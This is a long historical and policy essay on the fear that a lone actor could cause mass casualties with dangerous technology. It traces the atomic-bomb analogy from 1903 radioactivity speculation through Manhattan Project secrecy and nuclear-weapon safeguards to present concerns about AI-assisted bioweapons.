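# The fear that one person could cause a catastrophe with dangerous technology, and the atomic-bomb analogy

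## What the fear is and why the atomic bomb became its model

For more than a century people have worried that a new technology might let one careless, deranged or malicious person kill on a scale that once took an army. They first had this worry about atomic energy in 1903, decades before anyone knew how to release it. After 1945 the atomic bomb became the standard example, and writers have since used it as a model for fears about home-made bombs, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence.

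In September 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expressed the current form of this fear when he told interviewers that AI can already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, and that it "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'A billion deaths'* that Gates thinks small groups can now make a pathogen worse than smallpox, which used to take the resources of a state. Gates wants governments to make AI developers monitor and record how people use their systems.

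Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was more careful than Gates in a speech that October. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he gave AI-assisted bioweapons more weight than any other misuse of AI, but described the danger as "not yet realised". The two men partly disagree, since McCallum's warning depends on safeguards failing and Gates's does not. They were also partly talking about different things: Gates about what the tools make possible, McCallum largely about what terrorists have managed so far. Others doubt AI doomsday scenarios altogether. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed them as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), and suspects that the laboratories like them because they help with recruiting.

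The belief usually combines two claims. The first is that a lone actor, meaning a person who plans and carries out an attack without the help of a group or a state, could use technology to kill vast numbers of people. The second is that someone would actually do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Either claim could be false while the other is true, so evidence that murderous people exist does not show that they could succeed.

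Speakers often blur the distinction between one person and "small groups", as Gates does, although what a funded group can do in a rented laboratory is weak evidence of what one person can do in a kitchen. They also conflate people misusing AI with AI systems acting on their own, which is a separate fear with its own literature. Gates considers misuse by people the more imminent danger, and the Los Angeles Times found that many AI researchers also worry most about people, nations or groups turning the technology on their enemies.

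### Four versions of the fear

In the oldest version of the fear, a careless experimenter causes a catastrophe by accident. In *Images of nuclear energy* (1991), the historian of physics Spencer Weart quotes the physicist Ernest Rutherford on "some fool in a laboratory" who might blow up the universe without noticing.

The deranged insider does mean harm, and has a job that already gives access to dangerous materials, devices or knowledge. Weart finds a similar, earlier figure in the mad scientist of popular film. In *The Invisible Ray* (1936), Boris Karloff plays a researcher who builds a radium projector that can heal or kill, is exposed to radiation from his own work and becomes murderously insane. Later writers made the insider a military officer or a member of a laboratory's staff.

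A self-taught bomb maker has no such access, only a good education and a library. The American government took the possibility of such a person seriously enough to test it in the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, which was run to see whether a few physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

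The newest fear is of a novice who lacks even the relevant education and gets it from an AI system. McCallum had this person in mind when he spoke of unsophisticated terrorists becoming more capable. Researchers measure the danger as "uplift", which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet alone.

A safeguard against one of these people can be useless against another, so it matters which one a speaker has in mind. A careless experimenter would pass a background check, and locking up documents does not stop an insider who has already read them.

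### Intent, knowledge, materials and skill

A deliberate attack takes four things: the intent to do it, knowledge of how, the materials, and the practical skill to turn knowledge and materials into something that works. This list is a device for putting the cases in order, and nobody should mistake it for an established theory. It helps because each version of the fear takes some of the four for granted. With an insider, the open question is mostly intent. The self-taught bomb maker has intent and is busy acquiring knowledge, which leaves materials and skill. For the novice with an AI system, the dispute is over how much of the knowledge and skill a machine can supply. (The careless experimenter needs no intent, only the other three and some bad luck.)

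Knowledge and materials are hard to restrict because so many of them are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. In September 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such work could make the virus more dangerous, but the company acknowledged that it could also lead to better vaccines. It may be impossible to tell from the request alone which of these the researcher wants.

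Nuclear weapons have the same problem, since reactors can produce both electricity and material for bombs, but they also require ingredients that are very hard to get, which viruses and software do not. A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which splitting atoms throw out particles that split more atoms, all in a tiny fraction of a second. Hardly any substance can sustain this reaction. The ones that matter are enriched uranium and plutonium, known as fissile material, and nobody can make a nuclear bomb without one of them. Uranium from the ground consists almost entirely of a kind of atom that can't sustain the reaction, and the kind that can is so nearly identical that separating the two takes an industrial plant. Plutonium barely occurs in nature, so a country that wants it has to run a reactor and then extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel.

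The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how much effort they took. It had produced four bombs by the end of August 1945. The programme cost about $1.89 billion through 1945, in the money of the time, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took $1.19 billion of that, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took another $390 million. Together, the two sites that made the material received about 84 percent of the money, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 percent. Oak Ridge grew into a secret city of about 75,000 people, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) draws on a once-secret personnel report. It gives a peak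 of 125,310 employees and estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the project during the war.

These figures come from a government that was in a hurry and had no earlier plant to copy, so they do not set a minimum. But copying saved less than one might expect. The Soviet Union had documents from a spy inside the American project and still needed four years to build a nuclear industry, as Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), a study in the CIA's journal. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet effort involved about 600,000 people. This kind of obstacle is a material bottleneck, meaning a scarce ingredient or plant that stops people who know how to build something from building it. It stops only those who must make the material themselves, not those who can steal or buy it.

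Practical skill is easier to overlook than a factory. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that they find hard to write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, put it as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a beginner can memorise the rule for reversing a car with a trailer (turn the wheel the opposite way) and still fold the trailer against the bumper.

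In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the bomb also depends on this sort of tacit skill. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be put into words or symbols and so stored, copied and sent to strangers, according to the definition that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes from them. The first bomb designers had expected little trouble beyond getting the material. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother with Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers all retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in some sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted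 them back would have to go through something like inventing them again.

Dennis makes the more modest, and probably safer, claim that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but is unlikely to stop altogether. This judgement concerns states, which can pay for years of failure. A lone actor presumably has less patience and money, so a lack of tacit knowledge should be a greater obstacle, but we can't tell how much greater from the evidence on states.

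Skill also does not stay tacit for ever. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. In its early days each laboratory depended on the one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but now laboratories buy a machine. This is one reason arguments about biology go out of date so quickly. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a 2025 judgement by the research organisation RAND that turning an AI system's advice into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and experiments are needed to find out whether they can now coach a beginner through the laboratory work.

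### The bomb as a model

The atomic bomb is an odd model for the fear of one person, since half a million people worked to build it. Weart explains that the emotions came before the bomb. Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but early in the twentieth century journalists and novelists began to tell a new kind, in which one person could cause it by meddling with the atom. When the news from Hiroshima came, commentators invoked Frankenstein and doomsday before they had any accurate report of what had happened.

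Hundreds of scientists then deliberately encouraged the association in speeches and articles, hoping that fear would push people to prevent another war. Campaigners at Los Alamos mailed sand fused by the first test explosion to 42 American mayors as a hint of what a bomb could do to their cities. Incendiary raids had already burned out much of Tokyo, yet the atomic bomb came to stand for all the horrors of technological warfare. Weart was writing for the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear power as well as inspecting it, and he plainly thought the public was too frightened of reactors. His sources are mostly newspapers, novels and films, which show what images were circulating but not how many people believed them. Still, his main point depends on dates, and the exploding planets did appear decades before the bomb.

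Another, simpler reason the atomic bomb became the model is that a finished bomb is a single object that a handful of people can set off, although making one took an industry. Anyone who pictures the bomb and forgets the industry will find it quite believable that one person could cause a catastrophe.

### Three uses of the nuclear analogy

A nuclear analogy is an argument that draws a conclusion about another technology from how it resembles or differs from nuclear weapons. Such arguments are common in AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a February 2026 roundtable in Washington, open to officials and researchers, on what AI policy can learn from the nuclear age. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons and found that they use the comparison for very different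 purposes. Three uses matter most for the fear of the lone actor.

Some people cite the bomb as proof that one invention can threaten everyone. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the comparison partly on the grounds that the dangers are similar in size and that AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The second reason may make the comparison persuasive, but it doesn't show that the comparison is right. This use of the analogy leads to calls for international control, such as an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects that likening AI to the sudden destruction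 of a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that most of its uses have little to do with weapons.

Others treat the bomb as a secret that somebody might publish. This view implies classifying research, vetting papers before publication and persuading scientists to keep quiet. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade scientists to keep fission research secret before the war, but a study by Katja Grace, included in Hatz's review, credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best. The review also includes Toby Ord's observation that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. The project's costs are another reason to doubt the value of secrecy, since so little of the money went on the design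 that secrecy was meant to protect. But money is a poor measure of importance, and if a weapon doesn't require a large industrial plant, the instructions could be most of what an attacker lacks.

Writers also contrast the new technology with the bomb, arguing that the need for scarce material restrains the bomb but not the new technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy made this argument famous in 2000. GZERO Media's *Bioweapons, AI, and the end of the world, with Annie Jacobsen* repeats it for biological weapons, and Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, repeats it for AI, which spreads cheaply once a developer releases a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work). Gates uses the bomb both as a measure of destruction and as a contrast, since he says an attacker no longer needs a state.

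People who accept the contrast either look for another bottleneck to guard or conclude that there is none and turn to norms and defences. Advanced computer chips are the most popular candidate because few firms can make them. Hatz notes, and even supporters concede, that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that controls on chips may do little about a model whose weights are already public. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that, because development is spread over tens of firms and many countries, governments should put most of their effort into norms of responsible behaviour and less into trying to lock down the technology.

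## The careless experimenter and the smuggled bomb, 1903 to 1946

In 1901 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, working at McGill University in Montreal, found that thorium was slowly turning into another element. Until then chemists had thought atoms were unchangeable. Over the next two years Soddy and Rutherford worked out that radioactive atoms break down spontaneously and release energy, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the energy radium gives off. Sclove (1989), in *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, puts their result at about a million times the energy that the same weight of any known explosive could release.

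Soddy soon saw a danger in this. In 1903 he wrote that the earth was a storehouse of explosives, "possibly only awaiting a suitable detonator to cause the earth to revert to chaos". The next year, in a lecture to the Royal Engineers quoted in *The Origins of British Nuclear Culture, 1895–1939* (1995), he said that the man who found the lever by which nature holds back this energy "would possess a weapon by which he could destroy the earth if he chose". By 1904, four decades before anyone had a bomb, the discussion of atomic energy thus included both the careless individual who might cause a catastrophe by accident and the malicious one who might choose to.

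Physicists at the time had a fair idea of how much energy atoms contained but no idea how to release it. Nobody could make a radioactive substance decay faster or slower. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) note in *Nuclear Fission* that Soddy himself pointed out that, unlike in ordinary explosives, the breakup of one radioactive atom does not set off the next. This should have greatly weakened his own warning, since a detonator is useless if the explosion can't spread.

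In 1903 Rutherford joked to a Cambridge friend, the physicist William Dampier Whetham, that the right detonator might start a wave of disintegration through all matter and turn the globe into helium. Whetham got his permission to print the remark and put it in a popular book in 1904, where he called it "a nightmare dream of the scientific imagination". Skulls in the Stars' *Destroying the planet… with science!* reproduces the passage, which doesn't mention "some fool in a laboratory". That phrase comes from a biography of Rutherford published in 1939. Later writers have used the line as evidence of early dread, though it began as a private joke.

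In a letter to the chemist Arthur Smithells, Rutherford gave a reason not to worry. If atomic disintegration could spread, he wrote, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This is a good argument that natural events such as lightning or a volcanic eruption can't set it off, but it is much weaker for something that never occurs in nature, like a lump of purified uranium.

Other people worried about radium itself, which burns flesh and can kill. In January 1904 a London newspaper reported a French scientist's opinion that a kilogram of it could destroy the population of Paris if everybody came within its influence (the World Socialist Movement's *Fifty Years Before the Atom Bomb* reprints the report). Pierre Curie said in his Nobel lecture of 1905 that radium could become very dangerous "in criminal hands". He went on to speak of "great criminals who lead the peoples towards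 war", which people often leave out when they quote him (Today in Science History's *Explosives Quotes* gives the fuller text). He had rulers in mind as well as murderers, and he still expected new discoveries to do more good than harm. As early as 1911, the chemist William Ramsay pointed to a material bottleneck. He told the British Association that radium would make an undreamt-of explosive if it released its energy quickly, but that very little of it was available.

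H. G. Wells based his novel *The World Set Free* on Soddy's ideas. He wrote it after reading Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* on holiday in Switzerland in 1913, and dedicated it to that book. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) pointed out the debt as soon as the novel appeared. In the story, a solitary scientist learns to control atomic energy in 1933. During a world war in the 1950s, aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on more than two hundred cities. The bombs go on exploding for decades, and the survivors set up a world government. The narrator mentions that a man could by then carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, but in the plot governments destroy the cities.

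Soddy's warnings also shifted, from the man with his hand on the lever to general staffs. After war broke out in 1914, he watched chemists turn a process for making fertiliser into a way of making explosives, and in 1915 he asked an audience in Aberdeen to imagine the same war fought with atomic energy. By 1926, in a passage that Chemistry World quotes, he wrote that if the discovery came tomorrow, every nation would throw itself into applying it to war.

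### Did the images come first?

Weart argues that the emotions about nuclear energy are older than the devices, and he begins with alchemy. When Soddy realised what thorium was doing, he blurted out that this was transmutation, the alchemists' word for turning base metal into gold. Rutherford told him not to call it that, or people would have "our heads off as alchemists". In Weart's account, transmutation also stood for the corruption and rebirth of a person or of the whole world, so the new science became attached to an existing story in which doomsday and a golden age came together.

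Sclove's research on Soddy supports this. Soddy lectured on the history of chemistry at McGill and at first dismissed alchemy as a "mental aberration". He changed his mind and wrote a paper that made transmutation the ultimate goal of chemistry. Sclove thinks Soddy wrote it before he found transmutation in thorium, but concedes that the evidence is not conclusive. In 1908 Soddy speculated that some forgotten race had once mastered atomic energy, made the world a garden and then lost everything "by a single mistake". This is the careless experimenter again, placed in prehistory, and Soddy could not have got the idea from measurements of radium.

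Weart also draws evidence from popular culture. X-ray researchers got letters about "death rays" before anyone had discovered nuclear energy, and by the 1930s dozens of death-ray films had appeared, including the Karloff film with the radium projector. *The Origins of British Nuclear Culture, 1895–1939* gives an even earlier example, Robert Cromie's 1895 novel *The Crack of Doom*, in which a villain plans to blow up the planet with the energy in atoms. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity the following year.

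But Weart himself says the anxiety stayed in science fiction through the 1930s, while most of what the public heard about radioactivity was medical and hopeful. By 1930 shops sold about a hundred patent medicines containing radium, for complaints from warts to baldness, which suggests that the public was not terrified of it.

Weart goes a little too far when he says that the idea of exploding planets could not have come from any realistic appraisal of nuclear energy. Soddy started from a laboratory measurement that was roughly right, but he had to imagine the detonator and the single person who could use it.

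The atomic bomb confirmed some of these fears and refuted others. It showed that atoms hold enough energy to wreck a city and that a government at war would use it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. But the bomb also showed that ordinary matter would not catch. The chain reaction runs only in fissile material, and the first test did not ignite the New Mexico desert under the tower. The fear that a lone experimenter could cause such an explosion by mistake was also unfounded, because nobody assembles enriched uranium by accident in a university laboratory. A malicious individual plainly could not build a bomb the way the Manhattan Project had, but whether he could obtain one and set it off remained an open question.

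The bomb also proved the people who had mocked the fear partly wrong. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston compared those who wanted to suppress atomic research to apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, blamed Soddy for raising a "hobgoblin" and held that the creator had put some foolproof elements into his handiwork. He also had data to support him, since the heavy elements that would release energy by breaking up make up less than one percent of all matter. But as Badash and colleagues observe, one percent of the earth's crust is still a great deal, and Millikan had left out fusion, the joining of light atoms. In 1933 Rutherford called talk of using atomic energy "moonshine", at least with the means then at hand. Hardly anyone except the physicist Leo Szilard had thought seriously about a chain reaction, and he kept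 quiet about it. The sceptics were right that nobody was going to blow up the planet, but they had been wrong about the danger to cities, and this gave the public of 1945 some reason to distrust further reassurances.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

A version of Soddy's fear turned up inside the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller was thinking about a bomb that would work by fusion. Fusion needs enormous temperatures, and an ordinary atomic bomb would briefly produce them, so Teller asked whether the explosion might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If it did, the heat might fuse more nitrogen, and the fire might go round the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was to direct Los Alamos, took this seriously enough to cross the country by train and tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, at a lakeside house in Michigan. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer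 Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts the meeting in July 1943; the usual date is 1942.)

A fire spreads only if it makes heat faster than it loses it. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, looked at Teller's figures and found unjustified assumptions. Teller then reworked the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. To be on the safe side, they assumed higher temperatures than they thought a bomb would reach, and they still found no danger. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, summed up the result in 1947 by saying that however hot the air became, it would lose energy faster than fusion produced it, and the fire would go out. Teller and his co-authors added that more work was desirable. Their report remained secret until 1973.

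The public first heard a different story, from the novelist Pearl Buck. In 1959 she wrote in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate was lower than that. When another writer repeated this in 1975, Bethe called it nonsense, because "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

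Bethe was defending his colleagues thirty years after the event, so his word alone might not be enough. But Hawkins also describes a physical impossibility, and he wrote twelve years before Buck, when there was no story to rebut. Buck's article is also questionable, because many of the remarks it attributes to Compton in conversation match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus account, wonders how much of the interview took place. The scare and the calculation seem to have been real, but there were apparently no agreed odds.

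On the eve of the first test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered other physicists bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. This annoyed General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project. A few months later, Senator Richard Russell told Groves he had read in the papers that enough bombs might turn the earth into a new star, and asked for his theory. Groves replied that he did not worry, because "if it happens it will be all over", and that his best advisers were not worried either (transcribed in Ptak, 2019).

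Unlike Rutherford's fool, who worked alone and noticed nothing, Teller had colleagues who could find the errors in his calculations. Outsiders might still object that a handful of people had examined a risk to everyone in secret, and that nobody else could check their answer.

### The single secret and the Smyth Report

Five days after Hiroshima, the American government gave the press a book-length account of how the bomb had been developed, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth at Groves's request. The Smyth Report, as it came to be known, sold nearly 127,000 copies in its first eight printings and stayed on the *New York Times* best-seller list until January 1946. Yet many Americans talked about "the secret" of the bomb as if it were a formula on a sheet of paper, so that one traitor or one clever stranger would be enough to lose it.

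Groves wanted to give scientists a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could not, and his foreword warned that anyone who sought more information could be punished under the Espionage Act. The men who vetted the text followed written rules. They could release a fact if it helped readers understand the project and if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it from what was known, including the fact that the project had succeeded. That success was therefore itself useful information, and it could not be kept secret after the bombing of Hiroshima.

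The rules also let them release anything that a group of fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could find out for itself within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This is an early official picture of the outsider who has to work things out independently, and it describes a small group rather than a state or one person. It was a guess, which the government did not test, even roughly, until the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s.

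Under these rules, the report included the basic physics but left out much of the weapon's chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Groves reasoned that an average scientist could do little with the metallurgy and chemistry anyway, for lack of materials. James Chadwick, the head of the British mission to the project, was alarmed when he read the manuscript, but came to think that such a report might be necessary to protect the facts that really mattered.

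The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argues that because the selection included a great deal of nuclear physics and very little chemistry or engineering, readers came away thinking that the Manhattan Project had been all about physics. If she is right, a document meant to protect the difficult parts of the work had the side effect of making them easier to forget. That would also help explain why people still believed in a single secret after a best-seller had published many supposed secrets.

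### Bombs in crates

Most witnesses before the Senate's atomic energy committee in the winter of 1945 feared war between states. In testimony held by the National Security Archive, the physicist Philip Morrison described the ruins of Hiroshima and said that war could now destroy "not cities but nations". According to a newspaper report of the time, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard thought the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to scatter its industries and population out of reach, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. Oppenheimer told the senators that atomic weapons would be "very cheap" in ten or twenty years. In TIME's account, he was explaining why a concentrated industrial country had become easier to attack, not warning about private buyers.

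In the same hearings, on 5 December 1945, Senator Eugene Millikin asked Oppenheimer whether any detector could find an atomic bomb being smuggled across the border. Oppenheimer offered little hope, since the radiation from a hidden bomb might be very slight. He said that if someone hired him to search the cellars of Washington, "my most important tool would be a screwdriver", to open the crates. Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb* quotes the answer at length.

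A better-known and more dramatic version appears in *American Prometheus*, the South China Morning Post's review of Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer. In this version, the hearing takes place in 1946, and a senator asks whether three or four men could smuggle the parts of a bomb into New York and blow up the city. Oppenheimer says that of course they could, and mentions the screwdriver in reply to a second question. He may well have given the screwdriver answer on both occasions. The December exchange is safer to rely on because it has an exact date and a fuller text. Air & Space Magazine calls that session closed, but the government printed the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings for the same day in a 1945 volume, so the answer probably did not stay secret for long.

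In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and any other bomb would have to come from a country that had built an industry to make it. So the "three or four men," who sound like terrorists to a modern reader, would have to be working for a state unless they stole an American weapon.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials feared that one could be smuggled into the country. In 1950 the Truman administration approved Project Screwdriver, a study of detection methods that led to a secret programme of radiation detectors at ports of entry. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, and the other officials in charge decided that Moscow would never trust such weapons to low-level agents or American sympathisers, and would use a few senior diplomats with sealed diplomatic bags. Five of the first six detectors therefore went to New York, where most Soviet diplomats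 landed.

Ordinary people's fears are harder to establish. In the hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), Senator Russell told Groves that thousands of people all over the country were "living in tremendous fear of this atomic energy and its use". That was one politician's impression, and he had just been asking about radioactivity in Japan. TIME reported that Groves thought international control would need inspectors who could go "into every man's house". He was talking about checking on other countries, but finding a bomb hidden in a cellar would have required much the same access.

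The detectors in New York began work in August 1954. Over the next sixteen years they detected samples of uranium ore, reels of recording tape and quack medical devices containing specks of radium. They are not known to have detected a bomb.

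## The officer who might start a war alone, 1958 onward

Someone who works with finished nuclear bombs doesn't need a uranium plant to get one. In the 1950s, while detectors were in place in New York to catch a Soviet diplomat with a suspicious bag, the United States was giving thousands of bombs to its own crews. Fred Iklé, a sociologist, studied the danger this created at RAND, then a think tank for the Air Force. *Nuclear Explosion* reproduces a passage in which he recalled that, until 1957, American weapons had no safety locks and a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. He wrote that deterrence could not "dissuade a madman".

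A change in bomb design had increased the danger. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that early bombs opened at the front so that a crew could insert the plutonium core separately. President Truman thought the military would use any new weapon it had, so civilians kept the cores in their own vaults, with guards who were to shoot anyone who tried to take one without Truman's authority. An officer who stole a bomb would still have lacked the core needed for a nuclear explosion. Smaller bombs had no room for a removable core, so their makers sealed it inside, and anyone who had one of these bombs had a complete weapon.

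### The RAND study

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) examines how somebody might set off an American weapon by mistake or without orders, and what could prevent it. Iklé worked with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky. Neither kind of detonation had happened, but they took little comfort from that because the record was short and the number of weapons was growing.

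It treated mental illness as a matter of rates. Some members of any large force become psychotic every year, and if thousands of its members work with nuclear weapons, a few of the breakdowns will probably occur among them. The rate of illness is much higher than the rate of danger because most people who break down have no wish to blow anything up, but a commander can't assume that none do.

Later figures support the premise. Abrams, writing on the reliability of nuclear weapons crews, cites a study of 11,000 naval enlistees. The navy discharged about one in twelve of them for psychiatric illness during their first enlistment. In the 1980s the US Army had over 6,000 people with schizophrenia and another 7,000 with other psychotic disorders. These figures cover whole services, including many people who had no contact with nuclear weapons.

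Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons and making more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing unless it has gone through the conditions of a real flight. If a bomb will not work for an unauthorised user, it matters less whether a psychiatrist has correctly judged the airmen who handle it.

Historians of nuclear safety regard the memorandum as a key document, but it was part of a wider discussion. The weapons laboratories were writing their own safety reports by early 1959, and one of their later reports covered deliberate unauthorised detonation at length. The memorandum probably helped make the deranged insider a respectable subject for engineers to study. There is less reason to credit it with the coded locks, which the government finally bought mainly because it was worried about its allies.

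### Pairs, screening and coded locks

The Air Force began requiring the two-person rule around the time of Iklé's study. The rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, or to carry out a critical step without a second qualified person who would notice something wrong. According to Radiolab, two officers in the missile bunkers of the 1970s each decoded a launch order and compared the results. They then had to turn their keys at the same moment, so that one could not shoot the other and turn both. Each wore a sidearm in case his partner tried to force him.

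Requiring two people to act together works well against one person's breakdown, because two people are unlikely to have the same breakdown at the same time. It protects much less against two people who agree with each other, or against a superior who can give orders to both.

The Air Force introduced formal screening in the early 1960s through its human reliability program. Doctors and commanders checked people before they worked with nuclear weapons, kept watching them afterwards and could take them off the job. The economist Thomas Schelling had warned in 1960 that such screening might miss a "mischievous psychotic". Abrams came to a similar view three decades later after looking at the record of the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, where a well-developed system had still let unstable people through.

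Coded locks have a different history. Around the end of 1960, a group from Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found aircraft on the runway loaded with American nuclear weapons, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only control was an eighteen-year-old American sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb. Wellerstein says the worry about Turkey was that somebody could hit two American guards over the head, take their keys and make the country a nuclear power.

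The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, resisted the locks. They argued that no device could make a weapon both safer and more ready for use, and they cared more about readiness. President Kennedy overruled them. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962), his order of 6 June, committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. Engineers had first called the lock a "prescribed action link" but changed the name to "permissive action link", which sounded less restrictive to the military.

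A higher authority keeps the code, so the people who hold the weapon can't use it until that authority sends them the code. The first of these devices were little more than combination locks. Later ones permanently disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock.

Installing the locks took much longer than the order suggests. In 1974, when two NATO members were on the edge of war, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks, and fitting the rest took another two years. Weapons in the United States lagged even further behind. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, still believed decades later that he had put such locks on the Minuteman missiles in silos across the American plains. In a 2004 column, preserved in the blog post *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), former Minuteman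 launch officer Bruce Blair wrote that McNamara was wrong.

Blair became famous for adding that the launch code in the silos had been a row of zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused the locks inside weapons with the separate systems that control a launch. The correction is fair, but a code that every crew member knows is no barrier to any of them, whichever system it belongs to. Until the mid-1970s, the main protection against a rogue American officer in a silo was his partner.

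### General Ripper and the real generals

The public learned of this danger through fiction. In Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), an American general acting on his own initiative sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. Schelling discussed the book in his 1960 essay and complained that accidental war should not be left to novelists. Stanley Kubrick read the essay, found the novel and turned it into a comedy, *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, General Jack Ripper believes that communists are poisoning Americans through fluoridated water. He tells his men that war has broken out, launches the bombers under a plan meant for use after Washington has been destroyed, and keeps the recall code to himself.

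Ripper is a good test of the safeguards because he gets past the two-person rule. His crews are sane, watch one another and follow procedure, so they carry out a madman's order efficiently. Only a code held by his superiors would have stopped him.

The Air Force replied that this could not happen, and the studio put a notice to that effect at the start of the film. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, had made a similar claim two years earlier. *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, reproduces a newspaper report in which Power said that only the president could start a missile countdown. Goldstein and Miller divided the public debate between readers who trusted the "fail safe" techniques almost to the point of complacency and those who pointed to some fifty known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion.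 They remarked that both groups relied only on newspapers and RAND reports.

Neither camp knew about the advance permissions. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that in 1957 President Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the president could not be reached after an attack. A 1959 memo explained the policy to Power, the head of Strategic Air Command. Burr (2001) published Eisenhower's instructions after the National Security Archive had sought their release for eight years. One of Power's subordinates later said he used to worry that Power was not stable and could, under certain conditions, launch the force.

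So Kubrick's plot device was closer to the truth than the official answer to it. Officials said that only the president could start a nuclear war, but they had good reason to know that this left out the permission given to commanders. That permission applied only to a real attack when the president was out of reach, and a commander who wanted to abuse it would have had to deceive a lot of people, as Ripper does.

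The record since then is partly reassuring. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) notes that despite many accidents and close calls, no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, and there is no known case of an insider setting one off. It is unclear how much the safeguards contributed to this record. According to a laboratory document that the National Security Archive obtained, the risk of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

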